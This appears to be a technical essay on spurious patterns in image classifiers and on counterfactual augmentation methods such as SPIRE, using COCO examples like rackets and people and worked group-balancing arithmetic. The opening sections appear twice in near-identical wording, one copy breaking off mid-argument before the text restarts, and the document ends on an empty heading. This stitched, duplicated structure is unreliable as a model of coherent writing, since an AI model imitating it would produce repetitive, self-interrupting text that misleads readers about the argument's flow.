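# Extending counterfactual augmentation against spurious patterns beyond images and binary labels

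## What spurious patterns are and how counterfactual examples counter them

A classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so it does not distinguish properties that determine the label from those that merely accompany it. A model that predicts from an accompanying property relies on a *spurious pattern*, a correlation in the training data that may not hold later. In *counterfactual augmentation*, one remedy, researchers edit copies of training examples, changing one chosen feature and keeping the rest the same as far as possible. They add these *counterfactual examples* to the training data so that the accompanying property no longer predicts the label.

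### Tennis rackets and people

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2022) describe a simple example of a spurious pattern. They trained ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, on COCO, a set of everyday photos in which annotators have outlined the objects. The model found 86.6% of the tennis rackets in photos that also showed a person, but 41.2% in photos that did not. Whenever it reported a racket that wasn't there, the photo contained a person. They then removed only the people from photos that showed both a person and a racket, and ran the model again. Its prediction changed 63% of the time.

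The racket is the *core feature*, meaning that it is directly relevant to the label and its relation to the label stays the same when the data change. The person is the *spurious feature*. The label and the spurious feature each have two values, so the photos fall into four *groups*, which Plumb and colleagues call splits.

| | Person in the photo | No person in the photo |
|---|---|---|
| **Racket** | "Both": 86.6% correct; about 3% of photos | "Just Main": 41.2% correct; about 0.03% of photos |
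| **No racket** | "Just Spurious": 99.5% correct; about 51% of photos | "Neither": 100% correct; about 46% of photos |

In COCO, rackets appear in 3% of the photos and people in 54%, and 99% of the racket photos include a person. These rounded figures imply that about 5.5% of the photos with a person contain a racket, compared with less than 0.1% of the photos without one. A person is therefore real evidence for a racket, as long as the photos come from COCO.

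An edit moves a photo from one cell of the table to another. Adding or removing a person moves it sideways without changing the correct label, so this is a *label-preserving edit*. Adding or removing a racket moves it up or down and changes the correct label, so this is a *label-changing edit*. If a photo has both objects, removing the person leaves a racket without a person, and removing the racket leaves a person without a racket. Both results weaken the link between rackets and people. In a *balanced distribution*, the label and the spurious feature are statistically independent. Rackets are then equally common in photos with and without people, so detecting people does not help the model predict the label.

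Editing a photo leaves traces, called *artifacts*, which can become new spurious features. Plumb and colleagues remove an object by covering its bounding box with plain grey or having a second model paint over its outline, and they add one by pasting it in from another photo. If someone augmented the data only with racket photos in which a grey box hides the person, every grey box would come with a racket, and the model could learn to predict rackets from grey boxes.

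### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the problem

Weighted by the size of the groups, the racket classifier labels about 99% of COCO's photos correctly. Rackets without people are so scarce that finding every one of them would raise this figure by roughly two hundredths of a percentage point. Recall, the share of rackets that the model finds, is not much more telling. It comes to about 86% on COCO's own mix of photos and would drop to about 64% if half of the rackets had no person near them. Test photos usually come from the same source as the training photos and carry the same correlation, so reliance on people pays off in the test as well. (If one is certain that the mix will never change, Plumb and colleagues concede, the pattern may not be worth fixing.)

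The failure shows up in *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 41.2% for the racket classifier. That figure may be based on only a few dozen photos, because when a group was too small to measure, Plumb and colleagues added pictures from Google Images until it had at least 30. Still, the 45-point gap is large enough to remain even with considerable sampling error.

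Other datasets show the same gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos with land or water pasted in as the background. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report a more extreme case. They built images in which the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background agrees with it 98% of the time. Their model scored 97.5% on the validation images, which share that correlation, so anyone choosing between models by validation accuracy would have kept it. But it scored 0% on the worst group in those images, and 51.1% on a test set with four equal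 groups, which is about what guessing would achieve.

Larger models still have this problem. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini whether an object was present in COCO photos that did contain it. Its accuracy fell from 88.0% when the object's usual surroundings were in the photo to 67.6% when they were not.

### Correlation does not settle what a model uses

Plumb and colleagues look for spurious patterns by testing the model rather than by listing objects that often appear together in the training data. For a pair of objects, they take the photos that show both, remove one object, and count how often the prediction for the other changes. They tested the roughly 2,700 pairs that appear together in at least 25 training photos and kept the 29 for which the prediction changed at least 40% of the time. A human then has to judge which of these patterns are spurious,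 because the count is just as high when the model has good reason to use the removed object.

The grey box alone, rather than the missing person, is unlikely to explain the 63%, because masking an object changed the prediction a median of only 7.7% of the time across all the pairs. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) uses a stricter control in a similar test of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It erases an object while keeping the objects that usually appear with it, and subtracts each model's error on a question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photo.

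Plumb and colleagues' method, SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair), found pairs that a search for objects that often appear together would miss. People appear in 54% of all COCO photos and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, so the presence of a person doesn't help predict a toothbrush, yet the model relied on people to detect toothbrushes. Birds and sheep, another of the 29 pairs, are also nearly independent. A model can therefore rely on an object that isn't correlated with its target in the training data. Some of this reliance may predate COCO, because the network had already been trained on other images. Ties and cats form a negative pattern, in which the model treats a cat as evidence against a tie. Cats are in 4% of all photos but only 1% of those with a tie. Dogs and sheep also rarely appear together. Sheep are in only 3% of dog photos, though that is still about twice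 their rate in COCO as a whole.

A correlation in the training data is also not enough to make a model rely on a spurious pattern. Plumb and colleagues built small training sets of 2,000 photos for 13 pairs of objects and varied how often the two objects appeared together, up to 97.5% of the time. A model that relied on the correlation would do badly on balanced data, but for 5 of the 13 pairs, accuracy on balanced data hardly fell even with the most lopsided training sets.

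Which features a network uses depends partly on how easily it can pick up each one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on synthetic data in which one simple feature and several complex ones all predicted the label. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all of the complex ones made no difference. A network can therefore fail to use a feature that is perfectly correlated with the label if an easier one is available. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the model, and finds that availability can outweigh predictive value. Changing the size, colour or spatial frequency of an image's background changed how much models relied on the background.

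A model can rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature is easy to learn and fully reliable. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows this with simple linear classifiers on tasks where the core feature always determines the label and the spurious feature usually matches it, as when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The classifiers still gave weight to the background. The paper traces this to two kinds of skew that the correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical. In tasks of this type without either skew, the reliance disappeared. This is encouraging for methods that rebalance the data, but only for patterns that arise from a correlation in the training set. Plumb and colleagues expect their own repair to work less well on other patterns, and the toothbrush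 pattern appears to be one of these.

### Reweighting, penalties and the case for editing

Other methods can also make a spurious feature less useful to a model, and some usually take less work than editing examples. One approach is to balance the groups in the existing data. Subsampling, as described in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest, while reweighting keeps all the examples and counts the rare ones more heavily. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that such balancing matched more elaborate methods on the usual benchmarks. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains on the loss of whichever group is currently worst. It needs strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network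 may fit its training examples, because a network that fits every example perfectly has no worst group left to improve. With a strong penalty on large weights, it reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. Other methods leave the data unchanged and penalise the model for using the wrong features. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a term to the training objective that grows when the prediction is sensitive to parts of the input that an expert has marked as irrelevant.

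Balancing works poorly when a group is nearly empty. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land, so subsampling its four groups to equal size would leave 224 images. Reweighting keeps the rest but still relies on the same 56 images, which a large network can memorise. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) makes this its main criticism of methods that add no new samples. Penalties avoid this problem, but Plumb and colleagues suspect that their effect is often too local, because flattening a model's response around one training image may change little about its predictions further away. Editing photos adds new images to the scarce group.

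Delzer and Bender compared these approaches on nine small image datasets, most of them with 800 training images and as few as eight in a minority group. Adding counterfactual images gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine. On the images with the small square, this method's worst-group accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 50.3% for Group DRO and 4.8% for retraining the network's last layer on a balanced subset. However, I don't think these results clearly favor editing.

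## What spurious patterns are and how counterfactual examples counter them

A classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to inputs. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so it does not separate the properties that make a label correct from those that merely accompany it. A model relies on a *spurious pattern* when it predicts from a property that accompanies the label in the training data but does not determine it. Such a property may later stop accompanying the label. One remedy is *counterfactual augmentation*, in which researchers edit copies of training examples, changing one chosen feature and keeping the rest as far as possible. They add these *counterfactual examples* to the training data so that the accompanying property no longer predicts the label.

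### Tennis rackets and people

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2022) trained ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, on COCO, a set of everyday photos in which annotators have outlined the objects. The trained model found 86.6% of the tennis rackets in photos that also showed a person, but 41.2% in photos that did not. Every photo in which it reported a racket that was not there contained a person. When Plumb and colleagues removed the people from photos that showed both, leaving the racket in view, the model's prediction changed 63% of the time.

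The racket is the *core feature* because it is relevant to the label and keeps the same relation to it when the data change. The person is the *spurious feature*. Since the label and the spurious feature each have two values, the photos fall into four *groups*, which Plumb and colleagues call splits.

| | Person in the photo | No person in the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Racket | "Both": 86.6% correct; about 3% of photos | "Just Main": 41.2% correct; about 0.03% of photos |
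| No racket | "Just Spurious": 99.5% correct; about 51% of photos | "Neither": 100% correct; about 46% of photos |

In COCO, rackets appear in 3% of photos and people in 54%, and 99% of the racket photos include a person. Based on these rounded figures, about 5.5% of the photos with a person contain a racket, compared with less than 0.1% of the photos without a person. A person is therefore real evidence for a racket, as long as the photos come from COCO.

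An edit moves a photo from one cell of the table to another. Adding or removing a person is a *label-preserving edit*, which moves the photo sideways and keeps the correct label. Adding or removing a racket is a *label-changing edit*, which moves the photo up or down and changes the correct label. If a photo shows both, removing the person leaves only the racket, and removing the racket leaves only the person. Either edited copy weakens the link between rackets and people. In a *balanced distribution*, the label and the spurious feature are statistically independent. Rackets are then equally common in photos with and without people, so detecting people does not help the model predict the label.

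Edits leave traces, called *artifacts*, which can become new spurious features. To remove an object, Plumb and colleagues cover its bounding box with plain grey or have a second model paint over its outline. To add one, they paste it in from another photo. If someone augmented the data only with racket photos in which a grey box hides the person, every grey box would come with a racket, and the model could learn to predict rackets from grey boxes.

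### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the problem

Weighted by the size of the groups, the racket classifier labels about 99% of COCO's photos correctly. Rackets without people are so scarce that finding every one of them would raise this figure by roughly two hundredths of a percentage point. Recall, the share of rackets that the model finds, is not much more telling. It comes to about 86% on COCO's own mix of photos and would drop to about 64% if half of the rackets had no person near them. Test photos usually come from the same source as the training photos and carry the same correlation, so reliance on people pays off in the test as well. (If one is certain that the mix will never change, Plumb and colleagues concede, the pattern may not be worth fixing.)

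The failure shows up in *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 41.2% for the racket classifier. That figure may be based on only a few dozen photos, because Plumb and colleagues added pictures from Google Images to groups that were too small to measure until each had at least 30. The 45-point gap is large enough to remain even with considerable sampling error.

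Other datasets show the same gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds. It classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average and 60.0% in the worst group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) reported a more extreme case. They built images in which the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background matches the label 98% of the time. Their model scored 97.5% on the validation images, which share that correlation, but 0% on the worst group among them. It scored 51.1% on a test set with four equal groups, about the same as guessing, so choosing a model by overall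 validation accuracy would have missed the failure.

The problem persists in larger models. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini whether COCO photos contained an object that was present in all of them. Its accuracy was 88.0% when the spurious feature was also in view and 67.6% when it was not.

### Correlation does not settle what a model uses

Plumb and colleagues look for spurious patterns by testing the model, rather than by listing the objects that often appear together in the training data. For a pair of objects, they take the photos that show both, remove one object, and count how often the prediction for the other changes. They tested the roughly 2,700 pairs with at least 25 training photos in the "Both" group and kept the 29 pairs for which the prediction changed at least 40% of the time. A human then has to judge which of these patterns are spurious,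 because the prediction can change just as often when the model has good reason to use the removed object.

The model is unlikely to have reached 63% by reacting to the grey box alone and not to the missing person, because masking an object changed the prediction a median of 7.7% of the time across all the pairs. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) use a stricter control in a similar test of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They erase an object but leave the things that usually appear with it, and subtract each model's error on a question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photo.

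Using SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair), Plumb and colleagues found pairs that a search for objects that often appear together would miss. People appear in 54% of all COCO photos and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, so the presence of a person gives almost no information about whether there is a toothbrush, yet the model relied on people to detect toothbrushes. Birds and sheep are just as close to independent, and that pair is also among the 29. Ties and cats form a negative pattern. Cats are in 4% of all photos but only 1% of those with a tie, and the model treats a cat as evidence against a tie. Sheep are in only 3% of dog photos, though that is still about twice their rate in COCO as a whole. A model can therefore rely on one object to detect another even if the two are uncorrelated in the training data. Some of this reliance may come from other images the network learned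 from before COCO.

A correlation in the training data doesn't always make a model rely on a spurious pattern. Plumb and colleagues built small training sets of 2,000 photos for 13 pairs of objects and varied how often the two objects coincided, up to 97.5% of the time. A model that relied on the correlation should do badly on balanced data, but for 5 of the 13 pairs, accuracy on balanced data hardly fell even with the most lopsided training sets.

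Which features a network relies on depends partly on how easily it can learn each one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on synthetic data in which one simple feature and several complex ones all predicted the label. Scrambling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all of the complex ones made no difference. A network can therefore ignore a perfectly correlated feature if another is easier to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the model, and finds that availability can outweigh predictive value. Changing the size, colour or spatial frequency of an image's background altered how much models relied on the background.

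A model can rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature is easy and fully reliable, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They studied simple linear classifiers on tasks where the core feature always determines the label and the spurious feature matches it only most of the time, as with cows that mostly stand on grass and camels that mostly stand on sand. The classifiers still gave weight to the background. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that the correlation creates in the training data. In tasks of this type with neither skew, the classifiers did not rely on the spurious feature. This is encouraging for methods that rebalance the data, but those methods may help less with patterns that do not arise from a correlation in the training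 set. Plumb and colleagues expect this of their own repair, and the toothbrush pattern looks like such a pattern.

### Reweighting, penalties and the case for editing

Other methods can remove the advantage of a spurious feature without editing examples, usually with less effort. One is to balance the groups in the existing data. Subsampling, as described in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest, while reweighting keeps all the examples and gives the rare ones more weight. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that these simple methods matched more elaborate ones on the usual benchmarks. Group DRO, developed by Sagawa and colleagues, instead trains on the loss of whichever group is currently worst. It needs strong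 regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit its training examples, because a network that already fits them all perfectly has no worst group left to improve. With a strong penalty on large weights, it reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. Other methods leave the data unchanged and penalise the model for using irrelevant features. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) adds a term to the training objective that grows when the prediction is sensitive to parts of the input that an expert has marked as irrelevant.

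Balancing works poorly when a group has very few examples. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, so subsampling its four groups to equal size would leave 224 images. Reweighting keeps all the images but still relies on the same 56, which a large network can memorise. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) makes this criticism of methods that add no new samples. Penalties avoid this problem, but Plumb and colleagues suspect that their effect is often too local, because changing a model's response around one training image may have little effect on its predictions further away. Editing photos adds new images to the scarce group.

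Delzer and Bender compared these approaches on nine variants of five image datasets, most of them with 800 training images and as few as eight in a minority group. The method that added counterfactual images had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine cases. On the images with the small square, its worst-group accuracy was 88.3%, against 50.3% for Group DRO and 4.8% for retraining the network's last layer on a balanced subset. But the counterfactual method also used a model trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert, and Bender had helped to develop the method. On one set of tissue images, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

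### What SPIRE assumes and what it leaves open

SPIRE works with any type of model, but Plumb and colleagues list what it needs from the task and the data:

- The task is binary classification, so each image has one of two labels.
- Each image has a separate binary label for the spurious feature, such as whether it contains a person.
- Someone can edit an image so that the copy belongs to a different group, by changing its label, its spurious feature or both.

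The two binary labels produce a table with four cells, and the edits add images to the cells that have too few. COCO suits the method unusually well because its object outlines show which pixels to cut out or paste in.

Plumb and colleagues would also like to develop a single mitigation strategy that does not depend on the problem setting. SPIRE has separate rules depending on whether edits can change the label and whether the two classes are equally common. Label-changing edits are sometimes impossible. For example, removing objects from a photo of a runway cannot turn it into a photo of a street. A single strategy would relax the assumption about editing, since it would have to work with whichever moves between groups are possible. Plumb and colleagues do not mention tasks with many classes or numerical labels, but a strategy for every setting would also have to drop the assumption that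 labels are binary.

The SPIRE paper calls for handling more general spurious patterns, which would mean relaxing the assumption that the spurious feature is binary. Its examples are an object's colour, its position, combinations of several objects, and whether two objects are near each other or far apart. Distance doesn't divide naturally into two values, and a combination of five objects, each present or absent, has 32 possible values where SPIRE expects two.

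All of the listed conditions assume that the example is a picture, so moving beyond image classification drops that assumption. A sentence has no outlined objects to cover with a grey box. Even for pictures, Plumb and colleagues would like to make counterfactuals without annotated objects, which again loosens the assumption about editing. They tried shifting the network's internal representation of a photo as if a person had been added or removed, and having another model locate the object. Their remaining suggestion is a theory of how augmentation affects a model, which would relax none of the assumptions but would help predict when dropping one does harm.

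## How the augmentation rule works for images with binary labels

Before adding any edited photos, Plumb and colleagues describe a target dataset in which the spurious feature does not help the model. The number of edits SPIRE makes depends on how far the real training set is from that target. They call the object the model should detect Main (the racket) and the object it wrongly relies on Spurious (the person), and the four groups take their names from these terms.

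### The balanced distribution and the artifact condition

The target is the balanced distribution, which SPIRE defines by two conditions. First, the share of photos with Main, written P(Main), stays the same. Second, Spurious appears in half of the photos with Main, written P(Spurious | Main) = 0.5, and in half of the photos without it, written P(Spurious | not Main) = 0.5. In a balanced COCO, 3% of photos would still show a racket, but a person would appear in half of those photos rather than in 99% of them.

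Plumb and colleagues only equalize the shares. Making people rarer in racket photos than in other photos would reverse the correlation and penalize the model for relying on it. They set the shares to one half rather than the more obvious value, the natural frequency of Spurious, because of cases like forks and dining tables. About 76% of COCO's fork photos show a dining table, so forks with a table outnumber forks without one by roughly three to one. Only 10% of all photos show a dining table, and using that share would change the ratio to one to nine. Forks without tables would then dominate both the training target and the evaluation.

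SPIRE's second aim is to keep P(Main | Artifact) at 0.5, so that half of the photos with a given artifact contain Main. Artifacts include grey boxes and objects pasted in unusual places.

This makes the artifact independent of the label when half of all photos contain Main, but not when Main is rare. If 3% of photos show a racket but half of the photos with grey boxes do, a grey box is evidence for a racket. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that P(Main) might be the better value. They prefer 0.5 because it maximizes the loss of a model that predicts from the artifact alone, and because they never measure accuracy on photos with artifacts. Their choice is reasonable for a model tested on natural photos, but less so for one that will later see grey rectangles or badly composited pictures.

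The two aims can conflict, and adding many edited photos may also reduce accuracy on natural ones. SPIRE therefore moves the training data towards the balanced distribution, but sometimes only part of the way. It chooses the edits differently in each of three settings.

### Equal classes and label-changing edits

The arithmetic is simplest when edits can change the label and Main and Spurious each appear in half of the photos (Setting 1 in the SPIRE paper). A single number, p = P(Main | Spurious), then determines the size of all four groups. The objects tend to appear together if p is above 0.5 and apart if it is below 0.5.

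With 200 photos and p = 0.9, Both and Neither have 90 photos each, while Just Main and Just Spurious have 10 each. SPIRE makes copies of photos from the two large groups and edits them into the two small ones. It selects photos for each type of edit with probability (2p − 1)/2p, which is 0.8/1.8 or about 0.44 here, giving 40 photos out of 90:

- 40 photos from Both lose Spurious and become Just Main.
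- 40 photos from Both lose Main and become Just Spurious.
- 40 photos from Neither gain Main and become Just Main.
- 40 photos from Neither gain Spurious and become Just Spurious.

The original photos stay in the data, so each small group grows from 10 to 90 and all four groups end up the same size. The artifacts are also balanced, since Main appears in 40 of the 80 photos with a grey box and 40 of the 80 with a pasted object.

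QCEC (Quantifying and Controlling the Effects of Context), the method introduced in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018), makes similar edits but does not take group sizes into account. As Plumb and colleagues describe it, QCEC removes either Main or Spurious at random from each photo that has at least one of them. The 90 photos in Both provide 45 new photos for each small group. But a photo with one object can lose only that object, so the small groups provide 20 new photos for Neither, which was already large.

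| p | Training data | Both | Just Main | Just Spurious | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Before any edits | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.9 | After SPIRE | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.9 | After QCEC | 90 | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| 0.1 | Before any edits | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.1 | After SPIRE | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.1 | After QCEC | 10 | 95 | 95 | 190 |

QCEC weakens the correlation at p = 0.9. Main was in 90% of the photos with Spurious and 10% of those without it, and QCEC's edits change these figures to 62% and 33%. A model would still gain from relying on Spurious, though much less than before. SPIRE brings both figures to 50%.

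The rows for p = 0.1 show a negative pattern, like the one between ties and cats. SPIRE again brings every group to 90 photos, now by editing photos from Just Main and Just Spurious into Both and Neither. Each type of edit uses 40 of the 90 available photos, as before. But the artifacts now predict the label perfectly. To move a photo into Both, SPIRE pastes in the missing object, so every photo with a pasted object contains Main. To move one into Neither, it covers the object already there with a grey box, so no photo with a grey box contains Main. Painting over the object instead would leave a subtler trace, but that trace would still appear only in photos without Main.

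QCEC has nearly the same problem, since only 5 of its 190 edited photos contain Main. It also doesn't balance the groups, because it never adds objects and so leaves Both at 10 photos. The overall share of photos with Main falls from 50% to 27%, which makes the model more likely to answer "no".

### When the label is rare

Most objects appear in only a few percent of COCO's photos, which makes the full balanced distribution impractical. Preserving a small P(Main) would require many more edited photos without Main than with it, so editing artifacts would become evidence that Main is absent. If Spurious is also rare, putting it in half of the photos without Main could mean adding a hundred or more edited photos to Just Spurious for each original photo in it. For this case (Setting 2), Plumb and colleagues drop both requirements and require only that Main be equally common with and without Spurious.

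If the two objects appear together more often than chance, SPIRE creates δ new photos for Just Main and δ for Just Spurious, all by removing one object from photos in Both. The number δ is the smallest positive solution of

Both / (Both + Just Spurious + δ) = (Just Main + δ) / (Just Main + Neither + δ),

where each name stands for the size of the group. The left side is P(Main | Spurious) after the edits and the right side is P(Main | not Spurious). Cross-multiplying simplifies this to

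(Just Main + δ) × (Just Spurious + δ) = Both × Neither.

For example, an invented dataset, not from the SPIRE paper, has 300 photos in Both, 200 in Just Main, 300 in Just Spurious and 700 in Neither. Main appears in 50% of the photos with Spurious and 22% of those without it. The equation becomes (200 + δ)(300 + δ) = 210,000, or δ² + 500δ − 150,000 = 0, and its positive solution is about 211. Just Main grows to 411 photos and Just Spurious to 511. Main now appears in 300 of 811 photos with Spurious and 411 of 1,111 without it, about 37% in both cases.

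All 422 edited photos carry the same kind of artifact, and exactly half of them contain Main. They come from only 300 originals, so at least 122 photos supply two edited copies, one without Main and one without Spurious. The resulting distribution differs from the earlier balanced one. P(Main) has risen from 0.33 to 0.37, and Spurious appears in 42% of the photos instead of half.

The same equation can require more edits than the originals can supply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Both has 90 photos, Just Main 10, Just Spurious 910 and Neither 8,990. The solution for δ is about 546, but Both has only 90 photos to remove anything from. Plumb and colleagues therefore limit δ to the size of the smallest group that supplies photos, so no original has to provide several copies of the same edit. With δ at 90, Main appears in about 8.3% of the photos with Spurious, down from 9%, and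 1.1% of those without it, up from 0.11%. Main was about 81 times as likely to appear in photos with Spurious as in those without it, and is now 7.5 times as likely, which is a large reduction but still leaves the two far from independent.

This limit matters for some of the patterns that SPIRE found in COCO. Based on the rounded frequencies that Plumb and colleagues report, making forks and dining tables exactly independent would take more than four times as many edits of each type as there are photos in Both. For frisbees and dogs, it would take about nine times as many. The equation can be solved within the limit for rackets and people because people are so common. The solution is about 2.5% of the dataset, and Both makes up about 3%.

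If the objects appear together less often than chance, SPIRE pastes Spurious into δ photos from Just Main and δ from Neither. It then solves

(Both + δ) / (Both + Just Spurious + 2δ) = Just Main / (Just Main + Neither).

Half of the pasted objects again appear alongside Main. For ties and cats, the solution is to make each of the two edits on only about one photo per thousand in the dataset, because ties are rare with or without a cat.

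The rule for rare labels handles the earlier example with p = 0.9 as well as the rule for equal classes does. It gives δ = 80, using only removals, and leaves 90 photos in every group. It fails for p = 0.1 because adding equal numbers of photos with and without Main can raise P(Main | Spurious) from 0.1 towards 0.5, but never to the 0.9 found among photos without Spurious. The equation therefore has no positive solution. A negative pattern with a common label needs a different rule, and the one SPIRE uses does not meet the artifact condition.

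### When edits cannot change the label

For some tasks, such as telling runways from streets, SPIRE can edit only Spurious (Setting 3), so it cannot move photos between the two classes. The classifier that Plumb and colleagues trained for this task relies on airplanes. They treat the pattern as spurious because a later set of photos could plausibly include more empty runways.

SPIRE instead pairs every photo with an edited copy, which has Spurious removed if the original contains it and added if it doesn't. Each class then contains equal numbers of photos with and without Spurious, and P(Main) does not change. The augmented data therefore matches the balanced distribution exactly, whatever the original correlation was.

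But the artifacts are still correlated with the background. If 100 photos contain an airplane and 90 of them show runways, SPIRE adds 100 photos with grey boxes, 90 of which also show runways, so a grey box now predicts a runway as well as an airplane did. Pasted airplanes have the opposite problem because they go into the photos that had no airplane, most of which show streets. Label-changing edits avoided this by turning one racket photo into copies with and without a racket, each with a grey box. Without such edits, SPIRE could equalise the grey boxes only by making fewer of them, which would leave the groups unequal.

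SPIRE keeps every natural photo, so the original airplanes remain just as informative about runways in the augmented data. A model that could reliably tell pasted airplanes from natural ones could keep using the natural ones to detect runways. Whether a network does this has to be tested experimentally.

### How to measure a repaired model

Plumb and colleagues measure accuracy separately in each of the four groups, using only natural photos, so a model can't do well by recognising artifacts. They derive all their other measures from these results. *Balanced accuracy* is accuracy on the balanced distribution, which they estimate by reweighting the four groups. They also calculate two gaps:

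- The *recall gap* is accuracy on Both minus accuracy on Just Main. For rackets it is 45.4 points.
- The *hallucination gap* is accuracy on Neither minus accuracy on Just Spurious. For rackets it is 0.5 points, because the model reports more non-existent rackets when a person is present.

The hallucination gap is small, but Just Spurious is such a large group that it accounts for roughly 40% of the racket model's errors on COCO. Plumb and colleagues therefore report changes in each gap as a percentage of its original size.

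When one class is rare, accuracy depends heavily on the threshold, the score at which the model starts answering "yes". A low threshold finds more rackets but also causes more false alarms. Precision is the share of reported rackets that are real, and *average precision* summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. *Balanced average precision* is the same measure on the balanced distribution. The average recall gap and average hallucination gap are likewise areas under curves that plot the size of each gap against recall. *Mean average precision* is average precision averaged over object classes.

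A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better model. A repair usually lowers accuracy where the spurious feature helps and raises it where the feature hurts. If the loss is larger than the gain, balanced accuracy falls even though the gaps shrink.

### SPIRE against QCEC and Feature Splitting

The fairest comparison of the rules uses the 2,000-photo training sets in which Plumb and colleagues controlled how often two objects appeared together. They used the eight pairs of objects for which the correlation made the model rely on Spurious, varied p from 0.025 to 0.975, and averaged eight training runs for each. SPIRE had the highest balanced accuracy when p was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. At 0.4 and 0.6, no method made much difference, probably because the patterns were too weak.

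SPIRE succeeded at low values of p, even though its artifacts, grey boxes and pasted objects, predict the label perfectly there. Whatever the networks learned from these artifacts did not cancel the benefit of balancing the groups, at least on natural photos. Most of the five earlier methods in the comparison helped only when p was 0.9 or more. QCEC substantially reduced both gaps, but it lowered balanced accuracy when p was below 0.9.

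QCEC normally paints over the objects it removes, so its weaker results could have come from the editing technique rather than the choice of edits. Plumb and colleagues tested this by giving QCEC the grey boxes that SPIRE uses. SPIRE still had higher balanced accuracy and a smaller recall gap, which suggests that choosing the right number of edits for each group matters. The modified QCEC reduced the hallucination gap somewhat more, perhaps because it adds so many photos without Main. The realism of the edits seemed to matter less. In the runs used to choose SPIRE's settings, balanced accuracy was 70.4% with grey boxes and 70.2% with painting over objects, a difference well within the variation between runs.

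Feature Splitting, from *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), had the best average balanced accuracy of the earlier methods and was the only one that helped with negative patterns, though mildly. It edits no photos. Just before its final layer, a network summarises each photo as a list of numbers, which the final layer turns into a score for each object. According to the replication study *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), the method randomly splits the final layer's weights into two halves, each applied to its own part of the list. It reserves one half for learning from photos in which an object appears without its usual context. The training loss also includes a weight equal to the number of photos with the context divided by the number without it, which would be about 100 for rackets and people.

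Feature Splitting has a different goal from SPIRE. It is meant to make the network work without context while still using context when it is available, which *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* presents as an advantage. Using context helps on photos like those in the training set, but it leaves less incentive during training to close the gap between photos with and without people. The method also creates no new photos, so it has to learn about rackets without people from the 34 such photos in all of COCO. Plumb and colleagues add that dividing photos into "in context" and "out of context" becomes less plausible as the number of patterns grows, because one photo can be typical for one pattern and unusual for another.

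### One pattern in runways, 29 in COCO

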